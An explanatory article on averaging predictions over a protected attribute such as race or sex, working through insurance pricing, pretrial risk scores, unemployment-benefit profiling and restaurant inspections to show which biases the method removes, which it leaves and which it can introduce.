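# Averaging predictions over protected attributes: which biases it removes and which it can introduce

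## How averaging over a protected attribute works

Averaging over a protected attribute is a statistical method for making predictions about people without letting a characteristic such as race or sex influence the result. Law or policy often forbids institutions to consider certain facts about a person, which are called protected attributes. Institutions act on predictions such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or the likely cost of a policyholder's medical claims next year. A developer fits a model to records of past cases, and the model then uses the facts about a new person to compute the prediction as a number.

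The obvious way to comply is to leave the protected attribute out of the data. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) reviewed eight risk tools used in American policing, pretrial hearings, sentencing and parole, and found that none takes race as an input.

Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, because other inputs carry information about it. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Where only members of one race speak a certain language, a customer's native language has little to do with insurance claims except that it reveals race. A diabetes diagnosis does predict health costs, but some ethnic groups may be more prone to diabetes than others, so a model without ethnicity will also use the diagnosis as a partial substitute for ethnicity. An insurer can delete native language with little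 loss of accuracy, but would lose useful medical information by deleting diabetes.

The averaging method keeps inputs like diabetes and corrects their weights in the model. The developer trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that the weights on the other inputs no longer capture its effect. To score a new person, the developer computes one prediction for each value the attribute could take and averages them, using the same averaging weights for everyone. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this method in 2011, and statisticians call the averaging step marginalization. The developer needs to know the protected attribute for the people in the training data, but not for the person being scored.

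Whether the averaged predictions are unbiased depends on the definition of bias. Averaging removes some kinds of bias, doesn't affect others, and can make at least one worse.

### Three models

Let Y stand for the outcome, d for the protected attribute, and x for everything else the model takes in. The expression E[Y | x, d] means the average outcome among people who share those values of x and d. The full model estimates exactly this:

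f(x, d) = E[Y | x, d]

Insurers call this model's output the best-estimate price, because no other function of x and d has a smaller average squared error. The model can give different predictions for two people with the same x but different d, and that difference is called the direct effect of the protected attribute. The term describes only the predictions and does not imply that race or sex causes the outcome.

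The blind model, which insurers call the unawareness price, estimates the average outcome given x alone:

b(x) = E[Y | x]

A developer produces it by fitting Y to x, with no mention of d. But a basic rule of probability (the law of total expectation) ties it to the full model:

b(x) = Σ f(x, d) · P(d | x), summed over all values of d

Here P(d | x) is the share of people with inputs x who belong to group d. So the blind model is already a weighted average of the full model's predictions, even if d was never recorded. The problem is that these weights change with x. When x reveals a lot about group membership, the blind prediction is close to the full prediction for the most likely group.

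The averaged model replaces those shifting weights with fixed ones:

a(x) = Σ f(x, d) · P∗(d), summed over all values of d

The mixing weights P∗(d) do not depend on x. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) call each group's share of the population the most natural choice of weight, though others are possible. They also point out that population shares make the formula identical to the one the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 for partial dependence plots, a common tool for inspecting how a complicated model responds to an input. The full model can be of any type, from a simple regression to a neural network, because the averaging happens after the fitting.

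With two groups, coded 0 and 1, a line of algebra gives the difference between the blind and averaged models:

b(x) − a(x) = (f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)) × (P(1 | x) − P∗(1))

The first factor is the direct effect at x. The second measures how far the group mix among people with inputs x differs from the mixing weights. If either factor is zero for every x, the two models agree. The first factor is zero when the outcome does not depend on d once x is known, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that the two prices coincide in this case. The second factor is zero when x carries no information about d and the mixing weights are population shares.

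Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, base a definition on the same idea. It compares two insurers whose customers behave identically, in the sense that f(x, d) is the same for both. Each has the same number of smokers and the same number of women, but at one company the smokers are mostly women and at the other they are not. On this definition, a pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if both companies would charge a given smoker the same price. The averaged model passes this test, but the blind model generally fails because its weights come from each company's own customer mix. Averaging with population shares gives the predictions that a blind model would give if x and d were independent in the population.

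### Where the proxy effect comes from

The difference formula above works for any model, but a linear model shows more plainly what happens to the weight on each input. Suppose there is a single other input and the full model is

E[Y | x, d] = β₀ + β₁x + β₂d

The coefficient β₁ is the weight on x when comparing people within the same group, and β₂ is the direct effect. Suppose also that the share of group 1 changes steadily with x:

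E[d | x] = α₀ + α₁x

The blind model has no d in it, and fitting it amounts to putting the expected value of d in the empty place. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

E[Y | x] = (β₀ + β₂α₀) + (β₁ + β₂α₁)x

The weight on x has gone from β₁ to β₁ + β₂α₁. The added piece, β₂α₁, is the proxy effect: the extra weight an input receives because it helps to reveal a protected attribute the model was not given. Econometricians know it as omitted-variable bias. It vanishes if the attribute does not help to predict the outcome (β₂ = 0) or if x does not help to predict the attribute (α₁ = 0). The averaged model, with mixing weight p on group 1, is

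a(x) = (β₀ + β₂p) + β₁x

and the weight on x is back to β₁. Nothing here requires the coefficients to measure cause and effect. The formula links two regressions on the same data, and it holds even when both omit things that matter.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give an example in which the proxy effect doubles the weight on an input. The input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of belonging to group 1 is x, and the full price is ½ + x + d, where d is 1 for group 1 and 0 for the other group. The blind price is then ½ + 2x. The averaged price, with half the weight on each group, is 1 + x.

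The proxy effect can also be negative. In a variant of the same example, the chance of belonging to the costlier group falls from 0.875 to 0.125 as x rises. The blind price becomes 1.375 + 0.25x, so the weight on x is only a quarter of its true value. People with a high x are riskier because of it, but they are also more likely to belong to the cheaper group, and the blind model's weight on x combines these opposing effects. Averaging restores the weight to 1, so it does not always reduce a model's weight on inputs that correlate with group membership.

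### One hundred invented defendants

Yang and Dobbie made up a small data set in which every step is easy to check. It has 100 defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. Of the Black defendants 40 have a prior criminal record (80%), and of the white defendants 15 do (30%). The outcome is failing to appear in court. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model, gives these two equations for the predicted chance of failing to appear:

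Full model: 0.038 + 0.541 for a record + 0.330 if Black

Blind model: 0.111 + 0.707 for a record

Without race in the model, the weight on a criminal record goes up by about 0.166, consistent with the omitted-variable formula. Of the 55 people with a record, 40 (72.7%) are Black, compared with 10 of the 45 people without one (22.2%). Multiplying the difference between those shares, 0.505, by the direct effect of 0.330 gives 0.167, which matches the increase up to rounding.

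For the averaged model, Yang and Dobbie enter the population average of race, 0.5, for every defendant. In a linear model, this gives the same result as predicting once as if the defendant were Black and once as if the defendant were white, then taking the mean. In a nonlinear model the two procedures generally differ, and the formula for a(x) uses the mean of the predictions. Here the averaged model gives 0.203 to anyone without a record and 0.744 to anyone with one. Because the full model adds its terms together, other mixing weights would shift every prediction by the same amount and leave the 0.541 difference between these two predictions unchanged.

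The published coefficients and the figure Yang and Dobbie report for white defendants alone (a record adds 66.6 points) are enough to calculate how many people of each kind failed to appear. The table shows those counts beside the three sets of predictions.

| Defendants | Number | Failed to appear | Actual rate | Full model | Blind model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 35 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
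| White, record | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Black, no record | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Black, record | 40 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| All white | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| All Black | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing the blind model with the averaged one lowers the score of everyone with a record and raises everyone else's. Black defendants benefit overall because more of them have records. But the 10 Black defendants without a record get a higher score, and the 15 white defendants with a record get a lower one.

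How this affects decisions depends on the court's rule. A court that detained everyone with a score above 0.80 would detain all 55 people with a record under the blind model and nobody under the averaged model. A court that always detained the 55 riskiest people would detain the same 55 under either model, since both rank people with a record above people without one. In other models, averaging can change the ranking, for instance when the proxy effect has inflated the weights on some inputs more than others or has turned a positive weight negative.

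Regulators can use the comparison of the two equations as a test, as the Colorado Division of Insurance did in a 2023 draft rule. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the draft has an insurer fit its model with and without the protected attribute, and any variable whose coefficient shifts between the two may be contributing to unfair discrimination. The test would flag criminal record here, since its coefficient falls from 0.707 to 0.541.

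One weakness of the test, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes in general terms, is that it works equally well in the opposite direction. In the invented data, a model with race alone puts a weight of 0.60 on being Black, and adding the criminal record cuts that to 0.33. By the same reasoning, race is a proxy for having a record. Determining which variable is the proxy requires a prior legal or ethical judgment that race should not count, because the arithmetic alone is not enough.

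### What "bias" can mean

Averaging is meant to remove two kinds of bias, the direct effect and the proxy effect. The full model has a direct effect of 0.330 and no proxy effect, while the blind model has no direct effect and a proxy effect of 0.166 on the weight of a record. The averaged model has neither effect, but it does less well on other definitions of bias, which are often what people mean when they call a model biased.

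Many critics look first at the group gap, the difference between groups in their average prediction. In the invented data, it is 0.60 for the full model, 0.35 for the blind model and 0.27 for the averaged model. The averaged model's gap is the weight on a record (0.541) times the difference in how common records are (0.80 minus 0.30), and no choice of mixing weights would shrink it. Yang and Dobbie accept this remaining gap. They define a race-neutral prediction as one without direct or proxy effects, so by their definition a gap that remains after both are removed is not unwarranted. This definition will not persuade someone who thinks that Black and white defendants should receive the same scores on average. The dispute is about whether a difference in criminal records is a fair reason for a difference in scores, and the averaging method assumes that it is.

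Removing the proxy effect also does not always narrow the gap. Lindholm and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that a price free of proxy discrimination need not satisfy any of three standard tests of fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same outcome. Predictive parity requires outcomes to be independent of group membership among people who receive the same prediction.

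The paper also gives an example in which a blind model passes the first test while still relying on proxies. The model has two ordinary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the protected attribute d is continuous. All three follow bell curves centred on zero, and each is equally correlated with the other two. The full price is 2x₁ − 3d. The best guess of d from the inputs is (x₁ + x₂)/3, so the blind price is x₁ − x₂. The correlations of x₁ and x₂ with d cancel, so the blind price is unrelated to d. The averaged price is 2x₁, which rises with d. Averaging therefore removes a proxy effect but creates a group gap that the blind price did not have.

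Calibration within groups is a different standard, which requires predictions to match actual outcomes, on average, inside each group. The full model meets it exactly, because a least-squares fit with a term for race always does. The averaged model fails it, predicting an average of 0.64 for Black defendants, whose actual rate of failing to appear is 0.80, and 0.37 for white defendants, whose actual rate is 0.20. The blind model errs in the same directions by 0.12, and averaging increases the error to about 0.16. This is because averaging with equal weights subtracts half of the direct effect of 0.330, or 0.165, from every Black defendant's prediction and adds the same amount to every white defendant's.

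The method introduces this error, and how much it matters depends on what the score is for. A score that understates risk helps a defendant who hopes for release but would hurt a patient who needs a high score to qualify for treatment.

Predictions for individuals also get less accurate. Yang and Dobbie report that the full model explains 58% of the variation in who fails to appear and the blind model 49%. The figure for the averaged model works out to 47%. In principle, the averaged model can't avoid losing accuracy relative to the blind model, because the blind model has the smallest squared error of any model that uses x alone. In an invented health insurance portfolio, Lindholm and colleagues found average squared errors of 100 for the full price, 197 for the blind price and 218 for the averaged price. Most of that increase came from giving up d rather than from averaging.

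Overall balance requires only that predictions match outcomes on average over the whole population. An insurer needs it so that premiums cover claims. All three models in the table satisfy it, since each predicts 50 failures to appear, which is the actual number. For the averaged model, this depends on two conditions that Lindholm and colleagues identify: the full model adds the contribution of d to that of x, and the mixing weights are population shares. Without the first condition, balance generally fails. If the full model used the actual rate for each of the four kinds of defendant instead of the additive equation, the averaged model would predict nearly 54 failures.

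All of these measures assume that the recorded data are accurate. Averaging cannot detect discriminatory labels, which are recorded outcomes or decisions that discrimination has shaped. Suppose court clerks wrongly marked an extra 10 in every 100 Black defendants as having failed to appear, whatever their criminal record. The direct effect in the full model would rise from 0.330 to 0.430, and averaging with equal weights would then add 0.05 to everyone's prediction. Black and white defendants with the same record would still get the same score, but all the scores would be too high. If the clerks instead made false entries against people who already had a record, the error would inflate the weight on the record, and averaging would not remove it.

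The inputs can have the same defect. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then a criminal record means something different for a Black defendant than for a white one. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to correct for this problem, in algorithms or in human decisions, and of no government that adjusts the weight of a prior conviction for the offender's race. The only real solution they see is to find the source of the errors and look for inputs without them.

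## Unemployment benefits: the original proposal

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, illustrated the averaging method with data on unemployed Americans. The data came from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which the United States set up in 1993 and which states use to decide which benefit claimants must take part in job-search assistance. Benefits usually last up to 26 weeks, and the system is meant to identify, early in a claim, the people likely to use up their benefits.

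Each state chooses its own model. Most models predict the probability that a claimant will exhaust their benefits, as Olsen, Kelso and colleagues describe, and offices refer the claimants with the highest probabilities to mandatory services. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's 2007 *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 46 state agencies had a statistical model and 17 had never updated theirs.

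Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, describe how this worked in Kentucky. Researchers at the state university fitted a model to five years of claims to predict what share of their benefits claimants would use, based on local economic conditions and facts about each worker. Claimants predicted to use 95 to 100% got a score of 20, those predicted to use 90 to 95% got 19, and so on down to 1. The researchers gave each local office's places to the claimants with the highest scores. Selected claimants received a letter three or four weeks into the claim and had to take part to keep their benefits. After an orientation session, staff referred 77% of attendees to job-search activities that typically took four to six hours, and 14% to education or training.

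Federal regulations bar states from using sex, age, race, ethnicity or veteran status in these models, so the states use models that are blind to them. Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021), in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, explain how race can affect the predictions anyway. Minorities tend to live in certain areas, and profiling models often include measures of the local labor market. If employers discriminate against Black applicants, Black claimants will stay unemployed longer, and a blind model will attribute part of the extra time to where they live.

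The models are only moderately accurate. Black and colleagues report that the group selected by score in Kentucky drew 78% of its available benefits. A randomly selected group would have drawn 67%, and one selected with perfect foresight would have drawn about 93%.

### The procedure

Pope and Sydnor sort inputs into three classes. Socially unacceptable inputs are those that law or policy prohibits, such as race, gender and age. Contentious inputs, such as zip codes and credit scores, draw objections because they correlate with the prohibited ones. The remaining inputs are socially acceptable. The procedure then runs as follows:

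1. Fit the model to past claims with all three classes of input included.
2. For each new claimant, enter the true values of the acceptable and contentious inputs, but enter the population average in place of each unacceptable one.
3. Compute the prediction and select claimants by it in the usual way.

Step 2 enters an average value instead of averaging the predictions. The resulting probabilities can differ because 38 of the 46 state models in the Labor Department's count used logistic regression, which is not linear. The difference matters little for this program, because a logistic model without interactions between race and the other inputs ranks claimants in the same order either way. An office that fills a fixed number of places from the top of the list would pick the same people.

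An alternative to averaging is to delete the contentious inputs along with the unacceptable ones. Pope and Sydnor say that their method can remove proxy effects while keeping accuracy that deletion would lose. Like the diabetes diagnosis in health insurance, a zip code carries useful information besides what it reveals about race, such as how many local firms are hiring, and averaging keeps that information. In the example of the 100 defendants, deleting race and criminal record would give everyone the same prediction of 0.50, which explains none of the variation in who fails to appear, while the averaged model explains 47% of it.

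This advantage is common, but it can disappear when the proxy effect opposes an input's own effect, as in the insurance example where people with a high x were riskier but more likely to belong to the cheaper group. The most accurate price without the protected attribute was 1.375 + 0.25x. The averaged price was 1 + x, and deleting x would leave a flat price of 1.5. At x = 1, the most accurate price is 1.625, so the flat price is off by 0.125 and the averaged price by 0.375. The averaged price is three times as far off as the flat price at every value of x except the midpoint, where all three prices are equal. With a single input, deletion is more accurate whenever the proxy effect has the opposite sign to the input's own weight and is more than half its size.

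Van Landeghem and colleagues report that, on the profiling data, the procedure cut the share of Black jobseekers in the high-risk group from 22% to 16%, with some loss of predictive power. They do not say whether the 22% comes from a model that used race or from a blind one. This matters to a state deciding whether to switch, because its existing model is blind. If the 22% came from a model that used race, the regulations would already have brought about part of the fall.

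It is also unclear whether a fall to 16% is good for Black jobseekers. Where employers discriminate, a higher prediction for a Black claimant is accurate, and averaging by design understates how long that person is likely to be out of work. Van Landeghem and colleagues see an ethical problem in sending minority jobseekers to demanding mandatory sessions more often than others, but less of one if the program mainly offers extra opportunities. Kentucky's program had elements of both, since attendance was compulsory but Black and colleagues estimate that the requirement raised later earnings by about $1,000 and shortened time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. The university researchers who allocated the places chose at random among claimants tied at the last score with places left, so the study could compare 1,236 people who had to attend with 745 who did not. If services raise earnings, a lower share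 of Black claimants in the high-risk group means that fewer of them get that help.

In the same experiment, Black and colleagues found little evidence that people with higher scores gained more from the program. A state that ranked claimants slightly less accurately might therefore help them almost as much, though it would be worse at its stated task of finding the people who will exhaust their benefits.

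### Sorting inputs by social acceptability

Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, tested the method on restaurant inspections and also objected to sorting inputs into classes. They argue that people will disagree about which class an input belongs to, and that an input can seem acceptable by common sense and still correlate strongly with race. Yang and Dobbie share this view, and their method treats all inputs that correlate with race the same way instead of sorting them.

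The sorting can be arbitrary, as in the eight criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed. Six leave out education, employment or both, but all eight use the current offense, criminal history or past crime in an area, which probably correlate with race as well. The US Parole Commission kept prior convictions in its Salient Factor Score, a tool for predicting reoffending, but removed employment and education because it considered them so heavily correlated with race that using them would be unjust. Yang and Dobbie could find no clear principle behind such choices.

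The objection is a bigger problem for deletion than for averaging. Anyone who deletes the contentious inputs has to decide exactly which ones they are, and any "acceptable" input left in the model can still act as a proxy for a protected attribute. Averaging treats acceptable and contentious inputs the same way, since both enter at their true values with weights from the full model. It needs only a list of protected attributes, which federal regulations supply for unemployment profiling.

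Pope and Sydnor compare their method's accuracy with that of a model that omits the contentious inputs, so classing more inputs as contentious will tend to make averaging look better.

As with criminal records, averaging does not settle whether an input belongs in the model. If discrimination has left many Black jobseekers with gaps in their work history, a state that considers it unfair to count those gaps has to remove or change the input, and that decision is as open to dispute as the sorting was.

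### How people respond to the rule

The analysis so far assumes that the people being scored stay the same when the model changes. In practice, people decide whether to train or study partly based on how employers and lenders will treat them. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) studies the averaging method in a setting where people can respond to how they will be treated.

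Zhu starts from a 1993 model by economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. A decision maker, such as an employer, wants to accept qualified people and reject unqualified ones, but sees only group membership and imperfect evidence, such as a test result. Each person can become qualified at a personal cost. The groups are identical at the start, but the decision maker can end up treating them differently because low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling.

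For example, suppose groups A and B are the same size. The cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and a job is worth 1. The employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. At present, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified.

| Test result | Qualified people who get it | Unqualified people who get it | Chance of being qualified, group A | Chance of being qualified, group B | Average of the two |
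|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 10% | 80% | 63% | 72% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% | 52% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 14% | 7% | 10% |

The employer hires members of group A with a middle or high result, but members of group B only with a high one. In group A, becoming qualified raises the chance of a job from 40% to 90%, so the half of the group with costs below 0.5 become qualified. In group B, it raises the chance from 10% to 40%, so only the 30% with costs below 0.3 do. The employer's estimates are accurate for both groups, and the hiring rule based on them keeps them accurate.

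Coate and Loury found that affirmative action, in the form of equal acceptance rates for all groups, does not necessarily break this circle. An employer can reach equal rates by setting a lower standard for the group with fewer qualified members, which can give members of that group less reason to qualify.

A regulator would prefer to require the same standard of evidence for everyone, but cannot directly observe the standard an employer applies. Zhu points out that a machine-learning model makes the employer's beliefs available for inspection, so a rule can refer to them. Under the rule that Zhu calls "common identity", the employer scores everyone with the averaged model and accepts those who score above a cut-off. Assigning everyone to one chosen group, as the name might suggest, is only the special case in which that group gets all the weight. Zhu traces the rule to Pope and Sydnor, among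 others.

The rule works because stronger evidence raises the prediction for every group, so it also raises any fixed average of those predictions. A single cut-off on the average therefore sets the same standard of evidence for everyone. In the example, a middle result now scores 52% for everybody, and the employer hires everyone with a middle or high result. Members of group B gain as much from qualifying as members of group A, and half of group B qualifies. The two groups then have the same predictions, so the direct effect that the averaging was meant to remove no longer exists. Zhu proves that in Coate and Loury's model, only outcomes with equal standards remain under this rule.

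A blind model would do equally well in the original example, because nothing else reveals a person's group. But suppose applications also show an address that matches the applicant's group nine times out of ten, and people decide whether to qualify before they know where they will live. With a blind model, the employer would hire people with a middle result only if they lived in group A's area. Hiring would settle into a new unequal outcome, in which 48% of group A and 32% of group B become qualified. The averaged model would ignore the address because it predicts nothing within each group, so the unequal outcome could not last.

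An equal standard can still discourage everyone if it is high. If group B made up 70% of the applicants and the employer used population shares as weights, a middle result would score 48%. The employer would then hire only people with a high result, and the share of qualified people in group A would fall to 30%. This would leave group A worse off without helping group B. The choice of weights made no difference to the ranking of claimants in an additive profiling model, but it can matter a great deal once people respond to the cut-off.

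Zhu also extends the model to flawed data, including labels whose errors differ by group, unrepresentative samples, and features that look worse for some groups even among equally qualified people. Zhu reports that the rule's good performance persists "to a significant extent" despite these problems. The best weights depend on the statistical properties of the training data.

The model fits hiring or lending better than unemployment profiling because it assumes that people want to be selected and can invest beforehand to improve their chances. By the time people claim benefits, they can do little about their work history, and many would rather not be selected. Black and colleagues found that much of the Kentucky program's effect came from claimants who stopped claiming when the letter arrived, before receiving any services.

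## Restaurant inspections: groups with too little overlap

Health departments inspect restaurants to prevent food poisoning, but they hear about few of the cases that occur. Altenburger and Ho (2019) report in *Food Safety Magazine* that laboratory surveillance detects only about one in 30 infections with campylobacter or the common kinds of salmonella. In New York City, people reported 3,287 suspected cases of food poisoning in 2017. Yet foodborne illness puts more than 6,000 residents in the hospital each year, according to the CUNY Urban Food Policy Institute's *Eating Without Reservation* (2019).

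To get more information from customers, departments in Boston, Chicago, Las Vegas, New York and St. Louis experimented with systems that draw on Yelp reviews, Twitter posts or calls to 311, the number for non-emergency complaints. Some of these systems search for words such as "sick" and "vomit" to decide where inspectors should go. In *Assessing Restaurant Consumers' Food Safety Comments on Social Media*, Ajasa, Arendt and colleagues (2025) studied the terms that New York customers use on Yelp to raise food safety concerns.

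A model that uses review text can infer a restaurant's ethnicity even if the data has no field for it. Altenburger and Ho point out that the leading study of this approach, which Jun Seok Kang and colleagues published in 2013, used words like "Vietnamese" and "Chinese" as signs of a dirty restaurant and "Belgian" and "European" as signs of a clean one.

### Evidence of bias in complaints

Altenburger and Ho tested whether customers complain more readily about Asian restaurants, and summarized the results in an article for Food Safety News (2019). For New York, they merged over 77,000 inspections with calls to the city's 311 line about food poisoning from 2010 to 2017. For Seattle and the rest of King County, they used over 13,000 inspections and 152,000 Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013. Asian restaurants were more likely to draw complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score.

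Altenburger and Ho think customers are unlikely to notice something that inspectors miss. Most of the risk comes from the kitchen, which customers don't see. Foodborne illness also tends to take days to appear, while people usually blame the last meal they ate, and uncertainty about the source leaves room for preconceptions. An informal count in Slate (2014) is consistent with this. Of 100 Los Angeles restaurants that Yelp users accused of making them ill, 44 were Asian. The count is weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't adjust for how many of the city's restaurants are Asian or how clean they are.

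The comparison at equal scores is stronger, but it relies on inspectors to measure risk fairly. One inspector in King County cited violations at a rate orders of magnitude higher than others did. A study in King County found that violations predicted outbreaks, but studies in Miami-Dade County and Tennessee found no such link. If inspectors are harsher on Asian restaurants, an Asian restaurant is cleaner than others with the same score, and the comparison understates the customers' bias. If inspectors are more lenient, it overstates the bias. Cherng and colleagues claimed in 2022 that New York's inspectors discriminated against Asian restaurants early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The city's health department replied in *Rejoinder to article, "Health inspector ratings of Asian restaurants"* (2024) that it had found no evidence of this and that the article used an incomplete dataset.

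Customers' behavior can also change for reasons unrelated to hygiene. Charles, Guryan and Park (2025), in *Consumer Sentiment Towards Asians in the Early Days of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, found that demand fell at Asian restaurants inside Asian enclaves, with suggestive evidence that hostility toward Asians was a cause. A model fitted to complaints from calmer years could make inaccurate predictions from complaints made in such a period.

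Some people also complain less than others. Boxer, Hong and colleagues studied heating and hot water problems in New York apartments, and warn that residents differ in how readily they call 311. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, a study of consumer complaints, reports that victims from minority areas are less likely to complain, probably because of lower trust or weaker social ties. In King County, Yelp reviews are sparse in the areas where many Asian residents live. A department that relied on these reviews could send too many inspectors to Asian restaurants with a wide clientele and too few to restaurants in Asian neighborhoods.

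### Averaging with a biased input

Whether averaging over ethnicity helps depends on how a department uses the complaints. Suppose a city has 100 Asian restaurants and 100 others, and half of each group have a serious violation. Customers complain about 90% of the Asian restaurants with a violation and 50% of those without one. For the other restaurants, the figures are 50% and 10%. The city wants to predict violations using only complaints and ethnicity.

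| Restaurants | Number | With a violation | Full model | Blind model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, complaint | 70 | 45 | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| Asian, no complaint | 30 | 5 | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Other, complaint | 30 | 25 | 83% | 70% | 74% |
| Other, no complaint | 70 | 25 | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| All Asian | 100 | 50 | 50% | 58% | 59.5% |
| All other | 100 | 50 | 50% | 42% | 40.5% |

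The two groups are equally clean, and only the full model reflects this. It corrects for the customers' bias by treating a complaint about an Asian restaurant as weaker evidence. The averaged model cannot make that correction, because it gives the same score to any two restaurants with the same complaints. It does slightly worse than the blind model, widening the false gap between the groups from 16 points to 19. The proxy effect here is negative, because a complaint also suggests an Asian restaurant, where complaints mean less. Averaging removes this effect and so puts more weight on the biased complaints.

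Averaging works well on the same data if the city predicts complaints from violations instead. The full model predicts complaints for 90% of Asian restaurants with a violation and 50% of others with one. The averaged prediction is 70% for both groups with a violation and 30% for both without one. Averaging removes the customers' bias from the comparison between groups because that bias is now part of the direct effect.

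A department that wants to use complaints as an input therefore has to correct the complaints themselves. Altenburger and Ho originally hoped to remove the differences that come from ethnic bias. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* proposes statistical weights to make up for people who do not complain, but these do not address unfair complaints.

Dropping the reviews may be simpler. In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) reanalyzed the Seattle data behind Kang and colleagues' study. That study used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, all with extremely good or extremely bad scores, and many of the clean restaurants appeared in its sample more than once. When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean restaurants at random, the accuracy of a model based on review words fell from 83% to 69%, slightly below the 71% for a model based on past inspections.

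Altenburger and Ho then predicted the full range of scores, using almost all the inspections. The average squared error was 183.6 without Yelp data and 185.7 with it. So in Seattle, deleting the reviews from a model that also used a restaurant's location, cuisine and inspection history would have done little to harm its accuracy. They allow that better text processing might extract more information from the reviews. Their result does not cover New York's 311 calls.

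### Predictions with no data behind them

Even when the inputs are accurate, averaging requires overlap, meaning that every group contains cases with the same values of the other inputs. To score an Asian restaurant, the developer needs a prediction for a non-Asian restaurant that is otherwise identical. If the training data contain no similar non-Asian restaurants, the model has to extrapolate.

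In their abstract, Altenburger and Ho report that Pope and Sydnor's procedure "may be limited when protected groups have distinct predictor distributions" because of extrapolation, and that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse. They don't claim there that the procedure fails in every case, and they give no figure for the size of the risk.

The phrase "Vietnamese food" will appear in many reviews of Vietnamese restaurants but few reviews of steakhouses. So a model with that phrase as an input would have almost no data for predicting how a non-Asian restaurant with the same reviews would score.

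An invented example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose the input x ranges from 0 to 4 in group A and from 6 to 10 in group B, and the groups are the same size. The true outcome is x for group A and x + 2 for group B. With equal mixing weights, the correct averaged prediction is x + 1, which is 3 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 8.

Here x reveals the group perfectly, so the blind model predicts 2 and 10, as the full model would. Removing the attribute achieves nothing, and this is when averaging would be most useful. But averaging needs a prediction for group B at x = 2 and for group A at x = 8, and the data contain no such cases.

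Suppose the full model is a decision tree. A tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort the training cases into ever smaller sets, then predicts the average outcome of the set that a new case falls into. If it separates the groups first, then where a group has no cases, it has to use the nearest cases from that group. For group B at x = 2, those are the cases at x = 6, where the outcome is 8. Averaging 8 with group A's prediction of 2 gives 5. For group A at x = 8, the nearest cases are at x = 4, where the outcome is 4, and averaging that with group B's 10 gives 7. The averaged predictions are too high by 2 for group A and too low by 2 for group B.

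A linear model handles this example correctly. It learns that the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of x and that group B adds 2, then extends both patterns into the empty regions. But we cannot confirm from the data that the patterns continue there. Suppose that group makes no difference and the outcome instead jumps by 2 when x exceeds 5. The records would look the same, but the correct averages would be 2 and 10, while the linear model would still predict 3 and 9.

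A tree can also end up with 2 and 10. Splitting on membership in group B divides the training data in exactly the same way as splitting on whether x is above 5, so the tree gains equally from either split. If it splits on x first, it doesn't need to split on group, and averaging changes nothing.

| Full model | Averaged prediction at x = 2 | Averaged prediction at x = 8 | Direct effect implied at these points |
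|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Tree that first splits by group | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Tree that first splits by x | 2 | 10 | 0 |

All three models fit the records equally well, apart from small rounding within the trees. Testing them on new cases would not show which is right, because every real case has the inputs typical of its own group. Comparing average predictions with the average outcome would not help either, because the average prediction in each row is 6, the same as the average outcome.

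The mixing weights determine how the error is divided between the groups. Suppose group B makes up only 10% of the population and the developer uses population shares as weights. The tree that first splits by group would then predict 2.6 at x = 2, where the correct average is 2.2, and 4.6 at x = 8, where the correct average is 8.2. The error for group B is nine times the error for group A. A minority's scores come mostly from predictions for the majority, so they are affected most when those predictions are extrapolations.

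Flexible models make the problem worse. Trees cannot continue a trend beyond the data, because they only average outcomes in the training data. Random forests, which Altenburger and Ho used in their Yelp analysis, average many trees and have the same limit. Flexible models can also fit a separate pattern for each group, whereas a simple linear model uses both groups to estimate a common slope. The more inputs a flexible model can combine, the more often it will find combinations that occur in only one group.

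### How to check for overlap

Medical researchers face the same problem when they predict how patients would have fared under a treatment those patients did not receive. They call the overlap condition positivity. The simplest check is to compare the groups' distributions one input at a time, but *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) notes that this check is incomplete.

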